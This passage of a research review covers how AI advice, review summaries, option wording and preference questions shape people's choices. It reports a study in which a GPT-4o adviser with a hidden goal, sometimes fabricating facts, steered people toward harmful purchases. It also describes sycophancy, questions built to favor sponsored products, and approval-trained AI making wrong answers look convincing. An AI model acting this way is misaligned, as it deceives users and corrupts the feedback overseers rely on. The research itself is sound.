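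The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without AI, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left it almost unchanged (−0.03). Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic AI would widen the gap.

Their explanation is that people learn something from the AI but correct for the flattery they expect. Suppose two people would choose 40 and 60 on their own, and the AI's honest estimate is 50. The AI shifts its answer 5 points toward each user, suggesting 45 to one and 55 to the other. If both expect this, they correct the suggestion back to 50. If they then give that estimate and their own view equal weight, they choose 45 and 55, which halves the gap. If the AI instead shifts its answer by 15 points while they still expect only 5, it suggests 35 and 65, they correct these to 40 and 60, and neither changes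 their choice. This matches the pattern across the two chatbots.

Two other results are consistent with people correcting for the chatbot's flattery. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more, perhaps because they knew better what to expect. But these patterns don't show that people do this consciously, because people who took the slightly shaded suggestions at face value would also converge. If two people started at 40 and 60, received suggestions of 45 and 55, and moved halfway toward them, they would end up at 42.5 and 57.5.

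Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgment. The evidence supports this well for the tax bill. It is harder to say what improvement means for a gift to a stranger. In that case, people moved away from their first leaning and felt more confident about the result, but people who formed their preference during the conversation would probably feel confident too. Since real money was at stake, participants' preferences at that moment may well have changed, but the experiment had no follow-up, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

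Personal conflicts may work differently. Stanford University (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which users who got agreeable AI advice about such conflicts became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but still preferred the agreeable AI. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this research compared a sycophantic AI with one built to avoid sycophancy, not with no AI. In their own data, people also end up further apart with more sycophancy than with less. The findings on what users like seem to conflict, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. People probably welcome agreement about a quarrel more than agreement about a tax bill.

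### Moving together without becoming alike

One experiment found people's choices converging and the other found everyone shifting in the same direction without converging, but the two results are compatible. If everyone moves half a point toward personal focus, the average changes but the distances between people stay the same. Two camps that each move halfway toward the middle end up closer together, though the average may not change.

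Each experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the other's result. Rahman and colleagues compared their AI groups with people who had all read the same passage and whose advice clearly resembled it, so any convergence that AI text causes in general would have affected both groups. They measured how similar the advice was in wording and meaning, but not what people recommended. "Take the job, your partner will adjust" and "Turn down the job, your partner won't adjust" are similar texts with opposite conclusions. Only about 17 people in each group advised on each dilemma.

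Conlon and Schwardmann pooled 30 tasks in which a higher answer means something different each time. A general shift toward self-interest could cancel out in the average, because it would mean giving less to a stranger but perhaps working more for pay. If talking to a chatbot favors personal focus, people should give less to strangers and contribute less to a shared pot after the conversation, whichever way they were leaning. Analyzing the giving and shared-pot tasks separately would test Rahman and colleagues' finding on choices with real consequences.

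### When the decision comes before the shift fades

A shift that lasts ten minutes could matter a great deal to someone who accepts a job offer with the chat window still open, but it hardly matters to someone who will think about the offer for another week. People do act on these conversations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants, in which 75% of those who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. GPT-4o was allowed to make recommendations in that trial, so the figure may be lower for an AI that only helps people reason.

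Rahman and colleagues argue that the timing makes their result important, because earlier psychological research found that the values on a person's mind during a decision best predict it. Their own experiment doesn't establish that the shift in values affected decisions. Participants wrote their advice before they filled in the questionnaire, and because nobody scored the advice, it is unknown whether the people who talked to an AI were more likely to recommend taking the job. Writing the advice may have contributed to the shift, as self-perception theory would predict.

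The effect is also modest, so it would mainly change close decisions. But people tend to bring close decisions to a thinking partner, and the participants' average scores crossed from the social side of zero to the personal side. If the AI always pushes these decisions in the same direction, many small shifts could add up across a population, even if each person's priorities soon recover.

Waiting a while after the conversation before deciding would be a simple safeguard if the shift is as brief as it appears. Researchers could test this by having people choose between two real options either during the conversation or a day later, and comparing both groups with people who never talked to an AI. For systems that ask users about their values in order to serve them better, Rahman and colleagues recommend asking before the conversation or some time afterwards, since answers collected right after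 it may partly reflect what the AI has just discussed.

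## AI advice, summaries and lists of options

Someone who wants a fitness tracker might read an AI summary of customer reviews, ask a chatbot for a short list, and discuss the options with it before buying. The AI can influence the purchase at each of these points. It may distort the reviews by accident. Its advice may depend on how the shopper happened to describe the trackers. Or the company that runs it may have instructed it to favor a tracker the company profits from. The shopper can't easily tell which of these has happened, because the AI's text is fluent in every case.

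### Summaries that change the tone

Accidental distortion is the easiest of these to measure, because anyone can compare a summary with its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then counted the mismatches:

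changed-tone rate = summaries whose label differs from the source's label / all summaries

GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries differed in sentiment from the original in 160 of the 1,000 reviews (16%). Of these, 74 positive reviews and 39 negative ones got neutral summaries, while 26 neutral reviews and 14 negative ones got positive summaries. The other seven got negative summaries.

The table gives the rate for each model and splits it by direction. "More favorable" covers any move up from negative or neutral, and "less favorable" any move down.

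| Model | Reviews with changed tone | More / less favorable | Interviews with changed tone | More / less favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% / 8.1% | 24.8% | 14.2% / 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.6% / 7.3% | 22.1% | 12.0% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.5% / 8.0% | 21.9% | 11.6% / 10.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 10.7% / 23.8% | 26.2% | 16.4% / 9.8% |

Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to downplay positive sentiment in product reviews, but this is clearly true only of Phi-3-mini. The other three models shift sentiment in both directions about equally, and most of these shifts end at neutral. A shopper who read many such summaries would think customers' feelings were milder than they were, and might miss that one customer was furious, but wouldn't be pushed toward or away from buying.

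The measure is crude. A review on the border between neutral and positive can change label because of one adjective, or because GPT-4o-mini labelled it inconsistently. A short factual summary of an excited review will often sound calmer without leaving out anything useful. The measure also counts a summary as faithful if it stays positive but drops the only complaint about the battery. That omission is more than a framing effect, because it changes the facts the reader gets.

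The study also tested whether summaries overemphasized the beginning of a text. Such a summary could underplay a broken strap mentioned at the end of a review that opens with praise. The study split each source into thirds and counted a summary as biased if it was clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle third. Between 5.4% and 7.6% of review summaries were biased by this measure. Some of these may still be good summaries, since people often put their main point first.

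All four models date from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports an average changed-tone rate of 26.4% across all models, up from 21.9% in the first version. The models tested now included the newer Gemma-3-27B-IT, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* These data show no sign that newer models distort less, but even Gemma 3 is old by late 2026 standards, and someone should repeat the count with current models.

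The published version also tested people, who were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The changes in tone may not explain this, because they mostly canceled out in the first version's reviews. Perhaps a summary makes any product sound better because it is short and leaves out the reviewer's rambling. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need to compare two summaries that differ in tone but have the same length and facts. The study's researchers acknowledged that the stakes were low, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

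Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing the distortions and found that targeted methods can work. One method makes negative words less likely as the model writes. On a shopping site, this could replace an accidental distortion with a systematic one, because customers need negative words to complain.

### Which text the shopper reads first

Most shopping sites show both a summary and the reviews behind it, so a distorted summary matters less if people go on to read the reviews and correct their impression. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first saw the product's description, then either an AI summary or customer reviews, then the other. After each step, they rated the product and said how likely they were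 to buy it.

The researchers reversed the claims in real Amazon summaries to get the opposite verdict. In the positive summary of the camera, the autofocus was "fast and better than the A7Riii," a rival model. In the negative one, it was slow and no better. Some participants therefore saw a positive summary with negative reviews, or the reverse.

People's opinions shifted toward whatever they read, and negative summaries shifted them more than positive ones. When the AI summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had predicted. The order in which people read the two mattered most. Summaries had more influence when people read them first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only reviews could override a first impression.

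That is fairly reassuring for shoppers who read the reviews. Many won't, because the point of a summary is to save them from reading the reviews. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links below. Participants also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more, so they may not know when they need to check it.

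The experiment provides little evidence about subtle changes in tone. A shopper who reads that the autofocus is slow has been given a different claim about the camera, and can reasonably want it less. The change was also in participants' stated intention to buy for an imaginary friend, not in actual purchases. The researchers chose this setup to keep participants' own tastes and budgets out of the answers.

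### How a chatbot words the options

An assistant that gives a shopper a list also has to choose how to describe each option. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether classic wording effects still occur when a chatbot presents the choice. Their 1,648 participants first chatted with a bot about their preferences in a field such as music, then got one choice problem on a different subject.

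Half of the participants had an easy first part of the chat, with yes-or-no questions such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" The others had to compare artists described in terms of one another. For example, the fourth artist gave as many shows as the second, earned the same as the third and had two fewer stars than the first. They also had to remember the fourth artist's details for later. They found this version much more mentally demanding.

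Three of the problems tested framing effects. The other three tested *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. In one of these, people chose between two academic jobs, and some read that they already held one of the two.

Pilli and Nallur report the results as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages. If one wording splits people evenly, an h of 0.2 means the other wording shifts the split to about 60–40, and an h of 0.73 shifts it to about 83–17. In the original disease problem, h is 1.05.

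| Choice | What the wording changed | After the easy chat | After the demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, modeled on the disease problem | Description of the outcomes | 0.21 | 0.73* |
| Restaurant | Distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Public transit or car | With or without a message about sustainability | 0.23 | 0.57* |
| Budget allocation | Whether one option was the current one | 0.78* | 0.79* |
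| Investment | Whether one option was the current one | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| College job | Whether one option was the current one | 0.46* | 0.58* |

\* Statistically significant.

None of the framing effects was significant after the easy chat, but two were after the demanding one. Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing. That needs a test of the difference between the two effects, since one result can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably from each other. They rely on confidence intervals for this, but the intervals seem too narrow. In the framing problems they extend about 0.2 on either side, which is roughly one standard error if the 548 people in those experiments were split evenly over twelve groups. A 95% interval needs about two, and the reported p-values also fit the wider intervals. With a standard error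 of 0.21 for each effect, the test for the disease-type problem is

z = (0.730 − 0.205) / √(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 1.8

which falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. For the transit problem z is about 1.2. Earlier experiments in psychology also found that mental load strengthens framing effects, so the conclusion may well be right, but this study supports it only weakly. The transit problem is also an impure case of framing, because the message about sustainability gave people a reason that the other group never saw.

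The evidence for a status quo effect is firmer. Calling an option the current one had a clear effect in two of the three problems, regardless of how difficult the chat was. This matters for shopping assistants, which often know what the user already owns. An assistant might naturally start a list with "Keep your current tracker or switch to this one," which can favor the old tracker even if nobody intends it to. A list can also favor an option through a default or a decoy, as in the organ donation and pen experiments. As with the original disease problem, though, the results show only that the wording changed people's answers.

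### When the model is sensitive to wording too

Wording may affect an assistant's advice before the shopper sees it. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models made different decisions when the tone of a description changed, and others in which the order of answer options affected which one a model picked. A shopper who writes "I'm fed up with my tracker, should I replace it?" could therefore get different advice from one who gives the same facts cheerfully. The advice then looks like an independent opinion, although it partly reflects the shopper's phrasing.

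Pilli and Nallur's study offers some indirect evidence. They gave several language models the participants' demographic details and chats, and asked the models to predict each choice. Accuracy varied between problems, but the predictions shifted with the wording in the same ways as people's choices, and models from the GPT-4 family matched people more closely than GPT-5 did. However, the researchers had instructed the models to answer as a participant in a study, and the strongest version of the instruction included the words "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases." The models may therefore have been imitating biased people, and might not show the same biases when they give advice.

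Researchers could test this directly by describing the same tracker to an assistant, once as the one the user owns and once as a new product, with the same price and features, and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the assistant favored the tracker when it was described as the one the user owns, that would add to the user's own status quo bias.

### Advice from an AI with a hidden aim

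When influence comes from accidental distortion or sensitivity to wording, nobody has chosen its direction, but a company that earns a commission on one tracker has a reason to steer buyers toward it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which leading models had a sizeable ability to steer consumers toward sponsored products. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a harsher case, in which the adviser aimed to get people to choose something bad for them.

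The 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations. One group chose products to buy, including a fitness tracker, and the other dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation described what the user needed and offered four options. The best tracker met those needs within the budget. Another was suspiciously cheap, available only by pre-order, and had few or no reviews. A third had features the user hadn't asked for and cost too much. The last was cheap but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional situations, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

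Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All three advisers ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality traits. The first, neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden objective, scored at 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

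| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Rating of best option, compared with neutral group | | −0.59 SD | −0.84 SD |
| Rating of promoted option, compared with neutral group | | +0.48 SD | +0.68 SD |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
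| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Rating of best option, compared with neutral group | | −0.66 SD | −0.54 SD |
| Rating of promoted option, compared with neutral group | | +0.56 SD | +0.34 SD |

(SD means standard deviation. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, but the effect sizes that the researchers report match the 28.3% and 61.4% in their results section.)

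The hidden aim had a large effect. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the number of people who switched. With the tactics, ratings moved further in the purchases but less in the emotional problems. The tactics may also have made the adviser easier to catch. In the purchase group, 28.9% of those who faced the tactics (11 of about 38) raised the possibility of ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim (5 of about 38). Most participants in every group still called the adviser helpful.

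Sabour and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser needs only a hidden objective to manipulate people, not sophisticated techniques. I think this goes too far, because even the adviser without the list of tactics had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, and it had their personality traits at hand. The experiment shows that a list of named tactics adds little when an AI already has instructions to look for weak points. It doesn't show what would happen if a shop merely told its assistant to mention a sponsored tracker first, which is probably a more common commercial aim.

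In the purchase decisions, people who talked to the neutral adviser switched to a harmful option almost as often as to the best one, which the researchers suggest may be due to biases in the model. Since nobody made the choices without an adviser, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds just from thinking about the options for longer. The comparison between advisers is still sound, but the 28.3% doesn't measure the harm that ordinary AI advice causes.

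Participants were also judging what would suit a fictional user with stated needs. When they switched to the subscription tracker, they may have believed the adviser's account of it without coming to want different things from a tracker. That account could be false, since the version with tactics sometimes fabricated information. The ratings show that people's answers changed, and their beliefs about the products probably did too. The study involved no real money and no later measurement, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end, as they had to.

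### Advice that changed real spending

Two studies from November 2026 tracked what people did with their money. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) asked why people's spending responds less to their inflation expectations than standard economic models predict. They suspected that many households don't know how to act on their expectations. Someone who learns that prices will rise could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of the bank, but may do none of these.

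A July 2026 experiment randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group received information about recent inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. This design separated the effect of expecting higher inflation from the effect of being advised about it.

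Most people asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversations did little to change how uncertain people were, how they explained inflation, or how well they understood economic concepts.

This is the best evidence so far in this area that brief AI advice affects what people do, because people's actual spending changed. It is less clear that the advice changed what they wanted. A household that wanted to get through the year without debt may have kept that goal and learned one way to meet it. But people who don't understand the reasons for advice have trouble noticing when it is wrong for them. Expected inflation can also be a reason to buy sooner, before prices go up, and a different assistant could have stressed that instead.

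Nothing suggests that this AI had a hidden aim. It may have favored thrift because of its training or because of the questions, since someone who asks how to manage a tight budget will hear about cutting costs. Either way, thousands of people got advice that favored thrift. A lender's assistant could favor borrowing in a five-minute conversation with the same people.

Advice that moves everyone in one direction can also be good. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger linked their questions and the AI's answers to their trades. Adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds, which spread money over many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. The expected return that investors gave up by holding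 too few different assets fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios.

Investors chose whether and when to use the assistant. Baldinger compares changes over time between people who adopted it at different dates, which removes fixed differences between them, but some might have started using it just when they decided to tidy up their finances. The direction of the result is still informative, because a sycophantic assistant would have confirmed people's enthusiasm for their favorite stocks, and this one seems to have done the opposite.

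Investment also has a standard that most purchases lack. For a given level of risk, a higher expected return is better for almost everyone, so Baldinger could say that choices improved without asking what each investor wanted. That isn't possible when someone is torn between a tracker with a beautiful screen and one with a longer battery life. If the assistant persuades them to choose the better screen, it is hard to tell whether they discovered a preference they already had or the assistant created it.

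### Telling an accident from an aim

It is rarely possible to tell why an AI made a single recommendation, but a pattern across many can reveal the reason. When GPT-3.5-turbo changed the tone of Amazon reviews in its summaries, 79 summaries were more favorable than their source and 81 were less favorable, so the errors look accidental. In the purchase decisions in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people switched to a harmful option about 70 times and to the best option 6 times after advice from an adviser with a hidden aim, which is too one-sided to look accidental.

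An assistant's slant may have no commercial cause. Phi-3-mini made reviews less favorable more than twice as often as it made them more favorable, without being told to. An auditor who suspects a hidden aim should therefore keep the trackers, reviews and question the same, move the commission from one tracker to another, and check whether the recommendation changes. A shopper can't run this test, and neither can an outside researcher unless the company reveals which products earn it commissions and what instructions its assistant has.

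## Telling an AI agent what you want: instructions, choices and questions

Unlike an adviser, which leaves the final decision to the user, an *AI agent* acts on the user's behalf, for example by booking a flight, so it needs some information about what the user wants. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover because they didn't think to rule that out. People can write instructions, let the agent learn from their past choices, or answer its questions. These are all forms of elicitation, so each may affect which preference the agent serves.

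### Instructions against choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared instructions with choices in an experiment with 267 US adults. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still available, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They then chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs themselves. Their bonus came from one lottery, drawn at random from their own new choices or an agent's, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

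One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's first 13 choices, and another received the instructions. The *match rate* is the share of the person's 13 new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
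| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from harder pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistencies. The agent learned less from easy pairs, presumably because most people answer them the same way.

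The two agents disagreed on 25% of questions. With only two options, exactly one agent is right each time they disagree. If q is how often that was the agent with the choices, then

difference in match rates = 0.25 × (2q − 1)

The difference before rounding was 3.4 points, so q is about 0.57. The choices were the better guide only slightly more than half the time.

Participants also decided which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, not significantly more than half. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often don't know which method suits them. Participants did exaggerate the difference, and those who picked the instructions were wrong to expect them to do better on average. But the agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions, so the "better" agent could easily be ahead by a single question, which nobody could have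 foreseen.

People's instructions did worse than their choices, but instructions that Claude wrote from the same 13 choices worked about as well as the choices. Claude's instructions were also much longer than people's, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. The result shows that words can convey the information in the choices, but not that people had a rule in mind and failed to express it. Claude may have found a pattern that the person had never thought of as a rule. The benefit also depended on the AI, as AI-written instructions reached only 71% with GPT-5.4 in both roles.

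### What counts as getting it right

Later choices, though a natural standard, may favor the agent that learned from choices. Both parts of the experiment asked people to choose between lotteries, and seven of the 13 new pairs were altered versions of old ones. The agent may therefore have learned partly how a person picks between two lotteries on a screen. If the second part had asked people for prices instead, their earlier choices might have been a poor guide, as they were in the betting experiments.

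The choices helped most with people whose decisions conflict with standard economic theory. Someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory the preference shouldn't flip. The experiment could detect four effects of this kind. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none of them, and each additional effect lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given choices. An agent that copies the flip predicts the person better, but it may not serve them better if they would change one of their answers after seeing the pairs side by side.

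The order of the tasks may also have favored the instructions, because people wrote them just before making the choices that served as the standard and could have followed a rule they had just written down. Ellis and Huang tried to limit this by not telling participants that these choices would be used for scoring. The first 13 choices probably had less influence on the later ones, since *Does choice change preferences? An incentivized test of the mere choice effect*, a large experiment with lotteries, found no sign that choosing something makes people like it more.

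A different standard would be whether people approve of an agent's decisions after thinking them over. Suppose someone writes "take the higher average" and later, in a hurry, picks the option with the lower average. If later choices are the standard, an agent that followed the instruction was wrong. But on reflection, the person might see their choice as a slip and prefer that the agent had followed the instruction.

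But people may approve too easily. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help design agents to represent them on home energy. They corrected an AI-written description of themselves, watched the agent answer test questions, and refined it when its answers were wrong. Ten of the 12 then strongly agreed that it represented their preferences well. On new scenarios, which people answered without seeing the agent's replies, agreement between person and agent was mixed. The agents never gave a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favor and the person against in every clear disagreement.

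Some participants also shifted their views toward their agent's. One opposed automatic control of appliances, but decided after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by a third party. That may be a better statement of what the person wanted, or a new preference that the agent suggested. Fell points out that on such unfamiliar topics, people's own later answers aren't a stable standard either.

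A stricter test of approval would mix in decisions from an agent built for someone else and hide which agent made each one. If people approved of the other agent's decisions nearly as often as their own agent's, their approval would be weak evidence of how well their agent fits them. Asking again a week later would show whether they still approved.

Results from lotteries may also not apply to preferences that are harder to reduce to a few numbers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset, who said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity before rating AI responses. These priorities were weak predictors of the concrete features they rewarded, such as length. Specific requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. Past ratings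 also helped little. With a median of six conversations per person, personal information improved predictions of other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points.

### When the AI asks the questions

People who can't write good instructions may still be able to answer questions. In an early demonstration, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked each of 388 people to describe which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which could take their earlier answers into account. Depending on the group, GPT-4 invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended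 ones. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used their instructions or answers to predict their judgments.

GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than written instructions in six of ten comparisons, though not all the differences were significant. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the instructions than with no information. One person wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

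Participants also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. In the bread task, GPT-4 asked one person about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. The person replied that stealing to feed their family would probably be fine, but stealing to get back at the corporation would not.

### Discovery or construction

That person may have discovered a view they already held, in which case GPT-4's questions measured an existing preference. But they may instead have formed the view because GPT-4 asked, and the questions would then have helped determine what the agent later treated as their wishes.

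To look for signs of influence, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each new case after answering questions with the share who did so after writing instructions. The shares were similar, which makes a large push in one direction unlikely. But individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out, and writing instructions also made people think about the topic, which may have changed their views too. Predictions would improve whether GPT-4 had uncovered an old view or helped to create a new one that the person then applied, so better predictions can't rule out influence.

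In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents should help people construct preferences, since a shopper who has never heard of a feature can't say what they want from it. They asked 25 people about ten features of an imaginary sweater and offered examples or explanations to anyone who was unsure. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and someone who has just asked for examples may feel obliged to state a preference.

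Their mathematical model describes discovery rather than construction. Each simulated user has a target item from the start, and the features of that item define what the user wants. If S₁ is the set of features on which the user has a preference at the first turn, S₂ the set at the second, and F the set of all features, then

S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ … ⊆ F

The conversation can add preferences to the set but can't change what any of them will be, so the researchers have a right answer to score against. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led simulated users to their target 27.6% of the time after five turns, compared with 94.3% when it received their full preferences at the start.

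To tell discovery from construction, researchers could randomly assign people to different questions. In the bread task, one group might first answer questions about the thief's hunger and another about the shopkeeper's losses. After judging some cases, each group would answer the other's questions and judge again. Weeks later, both groups would judge new cases, along with a third group that had answered no questions. If the first two groups differed at first but agreed after answering both sets of questions, that would favor discovery. If the difference lasted, the order of the questions would have helped to construct the preference. Comparing both groups with the third would show whether the two sets of questions had pushed people the same way.

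Stability alone would not show that people had discovered their preferences, because constructed preferences can also settle, as may have happened in the market experiments on preference reversals. Early changes don't rule out discovery. In an experiment in *Preference discovery* (2025), researchers assigned people preferences over fictional goods, and people still changed their choices, mostly in early rounds.

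### Questions that change the outcome

A question can also change what an agent does without changing the user's preferences. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows this with simulated shoppers who have fixed preferences and answer honestly. In one example, a shopper choosing headphones gives comfort 22% of the weight, battery life 10% and a third quality 68%. Headphones A are better on the third quality, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?", the shopper says comfort and gets B, although A suits them much better.

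In 40 test cases, the agent picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after one designed to favor the sponsor. Telling the question-asking AI about the sponsorship, while instructing it to stay helpful, made no difference. The simulation had no human participants, so it shows how such steering could work but not how often it happens.

Questions also affect how closely people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions per decision, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a one-week deadline for installation.

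| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading it | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change because of personal preference | 19% | 11% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, though they didn't trust the assistant significantly more. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves may notice that the assistant listened but not that the lock will arrive a week late.

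The drop in preference-based requests is harder to interpret. One group got recommendations based on their answers, while the other got options picked at random, so the drop may reflect a better fit. But each question offered only two options, and a person with no view may have picked one and then treated the matter as settled. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask everyone the same questions and ignore half of the answers. Zheng and colleagues measured what people accepted, so their experiment can't show whether the questions changed what people wanted.

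### Preferences about being asked

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) built the questions into the software. Twelve people used a tool that generates small interfaces on request, such as a planner, and marks the parts that could be different. A mark might offer other layouts or ask for missing information. Participants said that 63% of the 169 preferences they rated had emerged from seeing a mark, and 79% of the preferences they acted on were alternatives the tool had shown them. One said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it."

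This sounds as if the marks created people's preferences, and if so, they also created some dissatisfaction. But people can also recognize something they would have liked all along, and the study didn't compare this interface with an interface without questions. People's layout choices didn't seem to carry over from one task to the next, although only six pairs of choices were comparable.

Preferences about how to be asked were more consistent. People who welcomed the marks in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third, though two of the three statistical tests of consistency narrowly missed significance. Seven of the 12 made rules for when they wanted each kind. One preferred prominent question cards for tasks with a lot of text, because a small question mark would be easy to miss. These preferences probably formed during the study, since the tool was new to the participants.

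It is unclear whether these preferences last. The study of repeated use had only three participants, who each completed six or seven sessions over three to four days. Several of their preferences about being asked seemed to settle by the second session. But from the fourth session on, the tool used each person's earlier responses to decide how to ask, so someone who had liked prominent questions would see more of them and have less chance to discover they preferred something else. All three broadly agreed with the tool's profile of them, but so had most of the people whose energy agents later disagreed with them.

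## AI systems rewarded for approval that they can influence

A developer who trains an AI on human approval hopes that people will approve of good outputs. But approval also depends on how an output looks, and the AI controls that too. Suppose an AI gets half of its answers right, and people approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

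Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.4 points. If the AI instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70%. Accuracy alone would have to rise by 25 points to achieve the same result. RLHF and similar methods reinforce whatever raises the score, and on a hard task better presentation may be easier to learn than better answers. This can happen without anyone intending it or the AI planning to deceive anyone.

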